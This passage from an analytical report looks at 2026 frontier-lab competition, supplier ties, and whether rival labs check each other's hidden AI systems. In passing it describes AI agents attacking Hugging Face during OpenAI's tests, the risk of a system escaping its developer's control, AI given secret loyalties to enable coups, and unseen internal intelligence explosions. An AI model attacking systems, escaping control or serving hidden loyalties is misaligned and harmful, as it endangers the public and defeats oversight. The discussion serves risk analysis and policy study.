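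The waiting period is meant to slow internal use, but it could also delay public releases. If Anthropic sold a new model during the 14 days, a competitor could use it for AI research before Anthropic's own researchers were allowed to. If the law required a wait of 60 to 90 days, labs would have a strong reason to keep a new model off the market for the whole period, unless the law also restricted what customers could do with it.

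The wait also depends on someone checking that the labs keep to it. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has committed to doing the same. But Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither lab gives evaluators the full access that employees have, partly because the labs want to protect their intellectual property. The more a lab's advantage comes from secret methods, the less it will want outsiders to see how it uses its models, so evaluators may see least of the work that gives a lab a hidden lead.

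### Lobbying against open weights

Labs could also make joint restraint easier by keeping newcomers out. OpenAI and Anthropic compete hard for customers, but in Washington both have warned about the risks of powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Their arguments have some merit. Amodei points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't revoke access, update the model's safeguards or stop misuse, and OpenAI has warned about distillation.

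Critics such as David Sacks call this regulatory capture, meaning that companies use regulation to protect themselves from competition. Closed labs would gain from stricter rules, because open-weight models limit the prices closed labs can charge and how long they can keep an ability to themselves. If the rules delayed open-weight models by six months, OpenAI and Anthropic could hold back a strong model for about six months longer before anyone else offered something similar. They would gain this even if their safety concerns were sincere.

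American companies can lobby together quite freely. The courts have long protected joint appeals to the government from antitrust claims, even when the companies want a law that would hurt their competitors. That is probably why the plaintiffs in *Buist* don't object to the labs asking Congress for regulation.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't agree on everything, though. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open-weight models "are not an argument against openness", and the company publishes some open-weight models. The two labs also backed different versions of a safety bill in Massachusetts. Anthropic's version required independent testing every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules, while OpenAI's did neither. Companies running a joint campaign to keep out competitors would probably have backed the same bill.

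### Safety cooperation or less competition

The events of 2026 can be read in two ways. Labs that had just seen AI agents attack a real company may have been trying to cooperate on safety before something worse happened, or a few leading companies may have been looking for a respectable way to compete less. Both could be true, since a slowdown might make AI safer and also protect the leaders' profits.

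The kind of limit says more about the effect on outsiders than the labs' motives do. The proposals differ in what they cover and in how easily rivals could catch a lab that cheats:

| What the limit covers | Who raised it in 2026 | How rivals would notice a breach | Likely effect on a hidden lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing models | Musk, as something labs could do | The launch is public | Lasts at least as long |
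| Using new models for AI research | Amodei, with a 60 to 90 day wait | Evaluators or leaks | Grows more slowly |
| Training stronger models | Pachocki, with a common ceiling | Evaluators or honest published scores | Shrinks as rivals reach the ceiling |

A limit on releases alone would help the labs most and everyone else least, because it would keep strong models from customers without stopping the labs from building or using them. It might reduce misuse by criminals, but it wouldn't address the risk that worried Amodei, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests. A ceiling on training would do more to reduce that risk. It would also shorten hidden leads, because a leader that reached the ceiling would have to wait while its rivals caught up.

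The main proposals were about training and internal use, which supports the safety interpretation. Amodei asked for laws that would bind Anthropic, and Anthropic delayed its own training before any rival agreed to do the same. A company that only wanted shared profits would have waited for the others. The labs also kept cutting prices and launching new flagship models.

No public evidence shows that labs have coordinated to withhold finished models. The closest example is the several weeks of work that Lehane described, but he was talking about safety.

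Tacit coordination would be hard to detect because it needs no meetings or messages between the labs. The clearest sign would be a lab that had a finished model, enough chips to serve it, no serious safety concern and customers willing to pay, but released it only when a rival did. Outsiders can't currently check any of these conditions, except perhaps whether customers would pay. If the companies have to hand over internal documents in *Buist*, the plaintiffs could look for messages in which executives discuss a release in terms of what their rivals would do.

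## What dependence on the same chip and cloud suppliers does to the rivalry

Even labs that never discuss their plans with each other buy computing power from the same few companies. Some of those suppliers build rival models, and some own part of the labs they supply. They can therefore affect how much a lab can sell and how hard its rivals compete with it.

### Who supplies whom

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It makes the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia and AMD design for many buyers, as well as the chips that Google (TPUs) and Amazon (Trainium) design mainly for their own data centers. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) points out that Broadcom helps Google design TPUs and also has a part in the equipment leases that give Anthropic much of its capacity.

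Google, Meta and SpaceXAI run large data centers of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity, so they depend more on outside suppliers.

| Company | What it supplies | Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Manufactures the chips | Small stake in Anthropic | None |
| Nvidia | GPUs | Stakes in both | Open-weight models |
| Broadcom | Chip design, equipment leases | Small stake in Anthropic | None |
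| Amazon | Cloud computing, Trainium | 14.7% of Anthropic, a stake in OpenAI, resells Claude | Nova |
| Google | Cloud computing, TPUs | 13.7% of Anthropic, resells Claude | Gemini |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, small stake in Anthropic, resells both | MAI models |
| Oracle | Data centers for OpenAI | Partner in OpenAI's Stargate project | None at the frontier |
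| SpaceXAI | Nvidia-based capacity for Anthropic | No known stake | Grok |

Several suppliers added to their stakes when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of stock, AMD bought $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and the memory maker Micron bought $1 billion each, and TSMC bought $500 million, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Anthropic will spend part of that money on chips and cloud services from these companies.

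### What the labs have promised to pay

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) sets out the computing deals that Anthropic named in its October prospectus:

| Supplier | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Capacity arrives 2028–2031 | Not stated |
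| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract or fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In limited cases, such as missed deliveries |
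| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Mostly if Lambda fails to secure its site in time |
| AMD | More than $20 billion expected | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract |

Press reports have given totals from $417 billion to about $900 billion for these commitments, because they count different things at different dates.

- **$417 billion** is the total that Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) gives for long-term commitments in early 2026, covering 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), relaying Fortune, dates the same sum to the end of 2025. The earlier date is hard to square with the $54.6 billion of non-cancelable commitments that Reuters gives for the end of that year, unless most of the contracts had yet to become binding.
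- **$518 billion** comes from a September draft of the prospectus and covers six suppliers. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom account for $413.7 billion of it, which is the roughly 80% that Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The rest is the SpaceXAI deal, which was then smaller, and the AMD deal.
- **$750 billion** adds up to $150 billion still under negotiation to more than $600 billion already signed. This explanation comes from Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026), a partisan site's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.
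- **About $800 billion** is what the nine deals in the table add up to at their full stated value, between $782 billion and $807 billion. It mixes minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates.
- **$895.4 billion** is Anthropic's own total, which it first published on November 2. It leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under contracts with no fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Those are the later TPU capacity and the AMD deal, so including them would bring the total to between $1.05 trillion and $1.07 trillion.

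By the time Anthropic listed, its own total had risen to $900.9 billion, with about $70.7 billion due within 12 months of September 30, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion in a year. It has plenty of cash, but it has to keep growing to pay these bills out of revenue.

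OpenAI has made commitments of a similar size. In September 2025 it announced that its agreement with Oracle was worth more than $300 billion over five years. The next month, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. In November, Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract with OpenAI. The two companies expanded it in February 2026, when Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

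These contracts make up less than half of OpenAI's total commitments, which Sam Altman said in November 2025 were $1.4 trillion over about eight years. Much of the rest came from chip agreements stated in gigawatts, some of which were only letters of intent. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing spending by 2030. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown like Anthropic's, so the two companies' totals aren't comparable.

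### Foreclosure by a supplier

A cloud company with its own AI models could weaken a rival lab by giving it less capacity or charging it more. Anthropic told investors that its business could suffer if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its computing power, according to Reuters. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also warned that the big cloud companies might favor their own models in pricing, placement or access to capacity.

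Cutting Anthropic off completely would probably be a bad deal for Google. Anthropic's minimum payments come to about $16 billion a year, and if a third of that is profit, Google would give up about $5 billion a year. Suppose Anthropic also lost $20 billion a year in sales. According to an estimate in Tom's Hardware, it keeps about 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers, so its profit would fall by $17 billion, and Google's 13.7% share of that loss would be about $2.3 billion. If Google earned 50 cents on each dollar of sales it picked up, it would need to win nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's lost sales to recover both losses. Many of those customers would go to OpenAI instead.

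Google could favor its own models at much lower cost by giving its researchers the newest chips first, promoting Gemini ahead of Claude to cloud customers, or asking Anthropic for a higher price when a contract ends. The existing contracts protect Anthropic's current capacity better than its future capacity, because its payments for TPUs arriving from 2028 to 2031 depend partly on how much capacity the suppliers make available.

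Anthropic is more exposed to SpaceXAI. Anthropic expects full delivery in December 2026 and will then pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is about twice what Anthropic spent each month on all its computing in the first half of the year. From early 2027, either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Before the prospectus, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, but the contract has grown since.

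SpaceXAI would also give up about $37 billion a year by ending the contract, unless it found other customers. According to WIRED (2026), its parent company, SpaceX, told investors that it had enough capacity for both its own models and its customers, and called this a "dual monetization strategy". SpaceXAI might still end the contract if its own models became good enough to make use of the chips, or if it had another buyer.

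If a supplier rationed a rival's computing power, both would have more reason to withhold their best models. With fewer chips to serve customers, the rationed lab would be more likely to reserve its largest models for its own research. The supplier's own models would face weaker competition, and so less pressure to improve. The reporting on Anthropic's prospectus describes such rationing as a risk but cites no case of a cloud company cutting a lab's capacity to help its own models.

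Anthropic is trying to make itself harder for suppliers to cut off. It uses four kinds of chips and has written software that moves work among them. According to UA.News, under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases computing capacity itself while other companies provide the land, power and building operations. It has signed five-year leases worth $125.2 billion under the plan. But the plan mostly protects it from cloud companies. It still needs chips, which are designed by a handful of companies and mostly made by one manufacturer.

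### Owning part of a rival

Google's shares in Anthropic give it a reason to compete a little less hard. If Google wins a sale from Anthropic, it gains its own profit on that sale but, as a shareholder, bears part of Anthropic's loss:

Google's net gain = Google's profit on the sale − s × Anthropic's lost profit

Here *s* is Google's share of Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* lists stakes of 13.7% for Google and 14.7% for Amazon. These figures date from just before Anthropic enlarged its share sale, so the true stakes are probably slightly lower.

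When a customer spends $100 on Claude, Anthropic earns about $85 after serving costs. If Google takes that customer, it loses $11.60 of the $85 because it owns 13.7% of Anthropic. Google loses more if the customer was buying Claude through its cloud, because it also collects a fee on those sales. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google together kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Claude sales they resold in 2025. At that rate, Anthropic earns $69 after the fee, so Google loses $9.50 as a shareholder and $16 as a reseller.

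| Company taking a $100 customer from Anthropic | Its loss if Anthropic sold directly | Its loss if it was the reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Google, with 13.7% | $11.60 | $25.50 |
| Amazon, with 14.7% | $12.50 | $26.10 |
| Amazon, with 23.8% | $20.20 | $32.40 |

The last row shows what Amazon's stake would be if it converted all its notes into stock. Amazon has kept a contractual cap on its ownership, so it won't do this for now. But the notes gain and lose value with Anthropic's shares, so the larger figure may be the better guide to Amazon's incentives. The calculation overstates the loss somewhat because it treats the reseller's entire fee as profit.

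These amounts are too small to stop Google from competing. If Google earns $50 from a customer who spends $100 on its models, it still gains $24.50 when that customer switches from Claude bought through Google. Google also takes customers from OpenAI and others, and loses nothing as a shareholder when it does.

Google's stake in Anthropic has a similarly modest effect on whether Google releases a model. If a stronger Gemini added $100 million a month to Google's profit and cut Anthropic's by $60 million, Google's share of Anthropic's loss would be $8.2 million, so the release would be worth $91.8 million a month to Google. The stake would change the decision only if the release cost Google the equivalent of between $91.8 million and $100 million a month.

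In 2000 the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop distinguished between a share of a rival's profits and control over its decisions. A company with a share of the profits but no control has less reason to compete with the rival, but the rival has as much reason as before to compete with its shareholder. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, and Amazon has no seat on its board or right to observe meetings, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. So the stakes might make Google slightly more willing to hold back a model, but they give Anthropic no reason to do so.

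Evidence that part-ownership affects competition comes mostly from other industries, and economists dispute it. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu studied American airlines, whose largest shareholders include the same investment funds. They tracked how fares on each route changed with the overlap between the airlines' owners, and estimated that common ownership had raised fares by 3% to 7%. Rising fares might instead have attracted the investors, so they looked separately at the ownership changes caused by BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another fund manager, which had little to do with airlines, and found a similar pattern.

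Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) reexamined this evidence in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. Azar and colleagues' measure combines the overlap in ownership with each airline's share of passengers on a route. Dennis and colleagues found that the correlation with fares came from the market shares, not the ownership data. Market shares and fares can move together for many reasons, such as a rise in demand for one airline's flights.

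The airline dispute is partly about whether managers compete less when their shareholders also own rivals, even if no shareholder tells them to. That question doesn't arise for Google, which sets its own prices and owns the Anthropic shares itself. But the airline studies can't show how much such ownership weakens competition in AI, and the arithmetic suggests the effect is small at present.

### What a shared supplier learns

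A company that supplies several labs has information about each that the others would like to have. Reuters notes that cloud companies that resell Claude can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. A supplier also knows how much capacity a lab has ordered and when it will arrive. Amazon has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion of financing in stages tied to computing-capacity milestones, so it has to follow Anthropic's progress closely. Broadcom works on chips for Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and announced a joint chip project with OpenAI in October 2025.

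Labs find it hard to observe each other's training, so information that reaches them through shared suppliers could make it easier to hold back on training together. If a lab learned of a rival's very large chip order within a month, it could respond almost as quickly as to a product launch. The information could also speed up competition, because a lab that learns a rival is about to train a much larger model may hurry to finish its own.

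A lab that learns of a rival's chip order can't tell from it what the chips are for or whether the resulting model will be any good. Suppliers have a strong commercial reason to keep customers' secrets, since a cloud company that passed them on would have trouble renting capacity to other labs. No public evidence shows that a supplier has passed one lab's plans to another.

### Why suppliers may want releases

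Some suppliers earn more when labs sell their best models. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Mint. If the three companies still kept 16 cents of each dollar of those sales, they earned about $1.25 billion in fees over the six months. Cloud companies also want to offer the newest models because their customers might otherwise move to a cloud that has them.

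Suppliers that only rent out computing power have less interest in releases, because they get paid whether a lab uses the chips for customers or for research. A lab that kept its best model in-house and ran it constantly would still bring them a lot of revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, and at most 27% on paying customers. Amazon will receive its minimum of $110 billion however Anthropic uses the capacity.

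The clearest financial pressure to sell access to AI systems comes from Anthropic's deal with Broadcom. Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of its lease payments by issuing notes to Broadcom that can later convert into shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). The notes normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost Anthropic another $1.68 billion a year, and converting at the discount would give Broadcom about 18% more shares than at the market price.

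Broadcom has a reason to want Anthropic to earn money. It has guaranteed part of a $63 billion lease financing and could owe up to about $43 billion if Anthropic stopped paying. But the guarantee doesn't require Anthropic to sell its best model, since Anthropic could earn the revenue from weaker models or its own coding tools.

Fixed payments also affect a lab's choice between customers and research, and the effect depends on demand. Once Anthropic owes the money, leaving a chip idle saves nothing. If demand is weak and chips sit idle, the company can serve a very large model to the public at little extra cost and has no reason to withhold it for lack of capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, however, demand exceeded Anthropic's capacity, and it bought $5 billion of short-term computing power at higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

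### What regulators have found

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered the companies to provide information about the partnerships a year earlier. The staff found that the cloud companies had received more than ordinary shares, including rights to part of the developers' revenue or profits and, in some cases, consultation rights, a degree of control or exclusivity. The developers had agreed to spend a large part of the money they received on their partners' cloud services.

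The staff raised concerns that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, make it expensive for a lab to change suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. The report didn't accuse any company of breaking the law, and it didn't study whether the partnerships had affected when labs released their models.

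Some of the arrangements have become less exclusive since then. Anthropic now buys from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. But chipmakers as well as cloud companies now invest in customers that then buy their products. The sums are also much larger, and three fairly separate partnerships have given way to overlapping ones, in which Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have stakes in both of the leading independent labs.

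Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the same three partnerships under its merger rules. In 2024 it decided that it couldn't investigate Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic further. It decided the same about Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but hadn't gained control. In July 2025 an inquiry by the agency recommended using its newer powers over digital markets to investigate Amazon's and Microsoft's positions in cloud computing, and the European Commission opened investigations into the same two businesses that November. Both efforts concern cloud computing in general, so they may make it easier for a lab to switch suppliers, but they don't directly address stakes in rivals.

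Merger law is poorly suited to these stakes. American companies must generally notify the government before they buy a large block of voting shares, but not before they buy non-voting shares. Most of Amazon's and Google's influence on competition would come from sharing Anthropic's profits, which doesn't require votes. The government can still challenge a non-voting stake in court, but it would have to show harm to competition, and the likely harm from stakes of about 14% is small and hard to measure.

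### Less independent and more alike

Relying on the same suppliers has made OpenAI and Anthropic somewhat less independent, mainly because a few companies can now hurt them. The strongest example is SpaceXAI's right to end its contract at short notice. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic only slightly reduce their incentives to compete with it, and neither company controls what Anthropic releases.

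The larger effect of depending on the same suppliers is that the labs face similar limits. A problem at TSMC would delay production of Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium together. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it can't quickly get enough chips to answer a rival's launch with a much larger model. When chips are scarce everywhere, several labs may independently reserve their largest models for internal use at the same time, which an outsider could easily mistake for tacit coordination.

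Shared suppliers also tend to keep hidden leads short. If Google sells TPUs to Anthropic, and Nvidia sells GPUs to everyone, no lab gets far ahead just by having better chips. This would change if Google kept its newest chips for itself. A supplier therefore does more to limit hidden leads by selling to its competitors than by competing hard against them and refusing to sell.

No published study appears to have shown that a supplier caused a lab to release or withhold a model. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic, which told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its compute. It began signing agreements for SpaceXAI's capacity in May 2026, the month before it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The extra chips may have made that release possible, in which case SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, helped a competitor sell a stronger model. But Anthropic was also working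 on its safeguards and costs, and nobody outside the company knows which of the three it was waiting for.

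## What rival labs with hidden systems check, and whom they leave unprotected

Even if no frontier lab released its best system, rivalry might still limit what each could do with it. Every lab could use its system to defend its computers, enter the same markets as its rivals and work out what those rivals were doing.

Outsiders benefit only if a lab's response to its rivals also helps other people. Suppose some widely used software has 100 serious flaws, and Lab A's hidden system and Lab B's system each find about 90 of them, with each missing a random ten or so independently of the other. If Lab B reports what it finds and the software's owners fix it, Lab A is left with about nine flaws it could exploit, though it may need only one. If Lab B fixes only its own copies, it is just as safe from Lab A, but a hospital running the same software is still exposed to all 90.

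### Two labs with equally strong hidden systems

When two labs are level and nobody else is close, neither can easily break into the other's network or take over a market that the other could also enter. Weaker labs are worse off because they can't buy the best models or learn from their answers, but still have to compete with products built using them.

Customers still get products and weaker models, but a software company that competes with both labs can't buy a model as good as their hidden ones anywhere. Governments do somewhat better, because they can hire either lab and ask one to assess the other's claims. They would have to be skeptical of the answer, since each lab gains if officials think its rival is dangerous.

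Rivalry between labs gives the public some protection when one lab would lose from what the other is doing, but very little when both would gain. Kwon and Casper describe a company that gives a powerful internal system full access to data on its users' behavior, emotional responses and social connections to keep them engaged. A competitor that saw this working would be more likely to copy it than to stop it.

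### One lab briefly ahead

The effects of a short lead can last much longer than the lead itself. Suppose a lab needs two months to take over a market with its hidden system. If its rivals need three months to build an equal system and six more to win the customers back, the lab controls the market for seven months. If it instead uses the lead to damage its rivals' research or steal their methods, they may never fully recover.

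*AGI and World Government*, an unfinished note from the research organization Forethought, considers what might happen after someone first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people. Very little might happen, because progress hits bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up. But if there is a large intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster, the first project might become a world government in practice, without anyone having planned it. Either outcome could follow from a three-month lead, depending on how much the leader's systems improve in that time.

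While one lab is ahead, its rivals can't match it, but a government can stop a company without an equally good AI system. It can send investigators, go to court or cut off the supply of chips, provided officials know there is something to stop. Stix and colleagues warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that an intelligence explosion inside a company might happen without any visible warning to outsiders, and that the company could gain a great deal of power unnoticed. Customers probably wouldn't notice either, because the models they already use would keep working.

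### Several labs with a common interest

Labs can leave outsiders unprotected without any agreement among themselves. Five labs with hidden systems might all prefer to keep those systems from customers, avoid inspections and replace the software companies that used to buy from them. None would then have a reason to object when another did so. Each lab would give governments much the same account and refuse smaller developers access to its systems.

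Differences between the labs matter more than their number. A sixth lab that earns its money in the same way as the other five adds little protection for customers. An open-weight developer or a cloud company that resells models might make its best systems available when the others don't, because it would gain from doing so. The public may get the most protection from employees who object, since they can see what a lab is doing and don't always share its interests.

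### One project or several

Many people have argued that several AI projects are safer than one because none of them can act unopposed. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this argument in response to proposals to merge the West's leading AI projects. It concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

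The worst outcome Forethought considers is a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by its researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that people who seize power normally need many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do these people's work would remove this obstacle. The danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to one leader, if someone has given them secret loyalties, or if only a few people can use their most dangerous abilities.

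When several projects are building advanced AI, other companies have systems of similar strength and experts who could recognize a secret loyalty in a model. Each project also has to sell good models to keep up with the others, so the rest of the world falls less far behind. If there were only one project, it could provide some of these benefits by adopting rules, such as letting many companies sell access to its models. But Forethought argues that a project could abandon such rules more easily than it could ignore competitors, because its survival wouldn't depend on following them.

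This argument is weaker if all the labs keep their best systems in-house. Outside experts then can't examine those systems, and the rest of the world falls behind several labs instead of one. The remaining protection is that each lab has a strong system of its own and may hear what its rivals are doing.

More projects also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of building a system that escapes its control. With five independent projects, the risk that at least one system escapes is about 23%. Five projects are then as safe as one only if the others can contain an escaped system about 80% of the time. They could contain fewer and still be as safe if a single project is more likely to fail because nobody is checking its work.

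Another objection to having several leading labs is that thieves have more targets. RAND, an American research organization, grades the security of AI labs from level 1, which stops amateur hackers, to level 5, which should stop the most capable governments. AI Frontiers reports that Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with level 2, and that a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. A single project would probably have more money and government help for security. But it would also attract more serious attacks, possibly before it was ready for them, so Forethought doesn't claim to know which arrangement would be more secure. Theft also weakens the balance between labs, because nobody knows to guard against whoever has the stolen copy.

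Competition may also make projects rush. Forethought expects Western companies to race less if they merge, though teams inside the merged project could still race each other, and regulators could slow the companies down without a merger. Rivalry sometimes improves safety, when labs inspect each other's models or want to look more responsible than their rivals. A merger's effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips might lengthen its lead and give it time to be careful, or it might lead China to pool its own.

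Forethought's conclusion depends on how these risks compare. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI systems pursuing the wrong goals below 10% and thinks the US government could secure several projects. Someone who thinks accidents are much more likely than coups could accept most of its reasoning and still prefer a merger. Collusion would also weaken the case for several projects, because colluding labs don't check each other, and outsiders may not be able to tell that they are colluding.

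Several projects can also become one in practice if the leader gets far enough ahead. To prevent this, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best. The leader could also have to sell other AI projects the parameters of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more chips. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, the second rule would limit the lead to about a year. Recent leads have been much shorter, so the rule would guard against an extreme case and do little to change ordinary competition.

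### Why a check depends on knowledge

A lab can't respond to an ability it doesn't know a rival has. Suppose Lab A develops a new ability that Lab B could match in three months, but Lab B learns about it only after five months. Lab A then has the ability to itself for eight months, unless Lab B happens to develop it independently. If Lab A had announced the ability on the first day, it would have had it to itself for three months.

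Defenders also need to know what they are defending against. Software owners learned from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview that attackers might soon have similar tools, a warning they would not have had if Anthropic had used the model only internally. A hidden system doesn't deter attacks either, because a lab considering an attack on a rival will hold back only if it believes the rival can detect the attack or strike back.

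This seems a good reason for labs to tell each other more, but a lab that learns a rival is close behind may cut corners to stay ahead.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Chance sets each team's skill between zero and a maximum, μ, and each team then chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of care. If the AI is not safe, everyone suffers a disaster.

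A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is the teams' enmity, or how much each minds losing to another. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes care s, the other team can overtake it only by taking less care than s − Δ. It would earn almost s − Δ by overtaking and (1 − e)s by letting the leader win. Overtaking pays whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't be more careful than Δ/e without losing the race:

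leader's care = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

If the lead is 0.25 and enmity is 0.5, the leader sets its level of care at 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With enmity at 1, the chance rises to 75%. If the teams are exactly level and know it, each cuts its care to zero and disaster is certain. Evenly matched labs are therefore the least safe in this model, even though they are best placed to keep each other's power in check.

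Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know less. The table works out two examples with two teams:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, e = 1 and μ = 2 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 and μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other and about themselves. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take more risks, while a team that knows nothing has to plan for an average race. But a real lab already knows roughly how good its own system is, so disclosure would tell it only about the others. Learning about the others raises the risk in the first example and lowers it in the second. The model is a good reason to worry about disclosure, but it doesn't show that secrecy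 between labs is always safer.

Adding teams can also make a race more dangerous. In a model where each team knows only its own skill, with enmity between teams (e) at 1 and the importance of skill relative to risk-taking (μ) at 2, the chance of disaster is 33% with two teams and 67% with five.

The model leaves out the danger that worries Forethought, which is that the winner could mistreat the public. It treats a safe victory as good for the winner and less good for its rivals, and includes no one else. A single team with no competitors would take full care, so the model's assumptions almost guarantee that it favors one project. It also assumes one race with one winner, whereas labs release new AI models every few weeks and can recover from falling behind.

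### What outsiders can find out

Most checks on AI models have focused on the period just before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this is inadequate, since a lab can misuse or lose control of a model, or have it stolen, before any customer sees it. Newer laws give officials some information about internal use. As Kwon and Casper explain, they differ in what officials learn and when:

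| Law | What a lab must tell officials about internal systems | What officials still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Its general safety procedures, and serious incidents even if it never releases the model | The detailed report on a model's abilities, which is tied to putting the model on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly risk summaries, and serious incidents within 15 days | The test data behind the summaries, or a register of the labs covered |
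| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Quarterly risk summaries, serious incidents within 72 hours, and registration as a developer | The test data, or a list of the systems each lab uses |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. They also require labs to review risks before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. A lab could use a model a little more each week and argue that its use wasn't yet extensive.

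Incident reports are useful after something goes wrong, but they don't reveal that a lab has quietly pulled ahead. Some laws let officials ask for more, but they first need to know what to ask for. At American nuclear plants, by comparison, government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. California protects safety employees who report problems, which may be the best way to learn about a system that works as its owner intended. Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's law.

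Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller list of what labs should report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Labs would report how their internal models differ from the public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and how much of the lab's computing they use. They would also report how long the models work without human direction, who can use them, and how well the safeguards held up in tests. The proposal covers any model that does sensitive work such as training other models, even if customers can use it too. Otherwise, a lab could avoid reporting its most important internal uses by selling a version of the same model.

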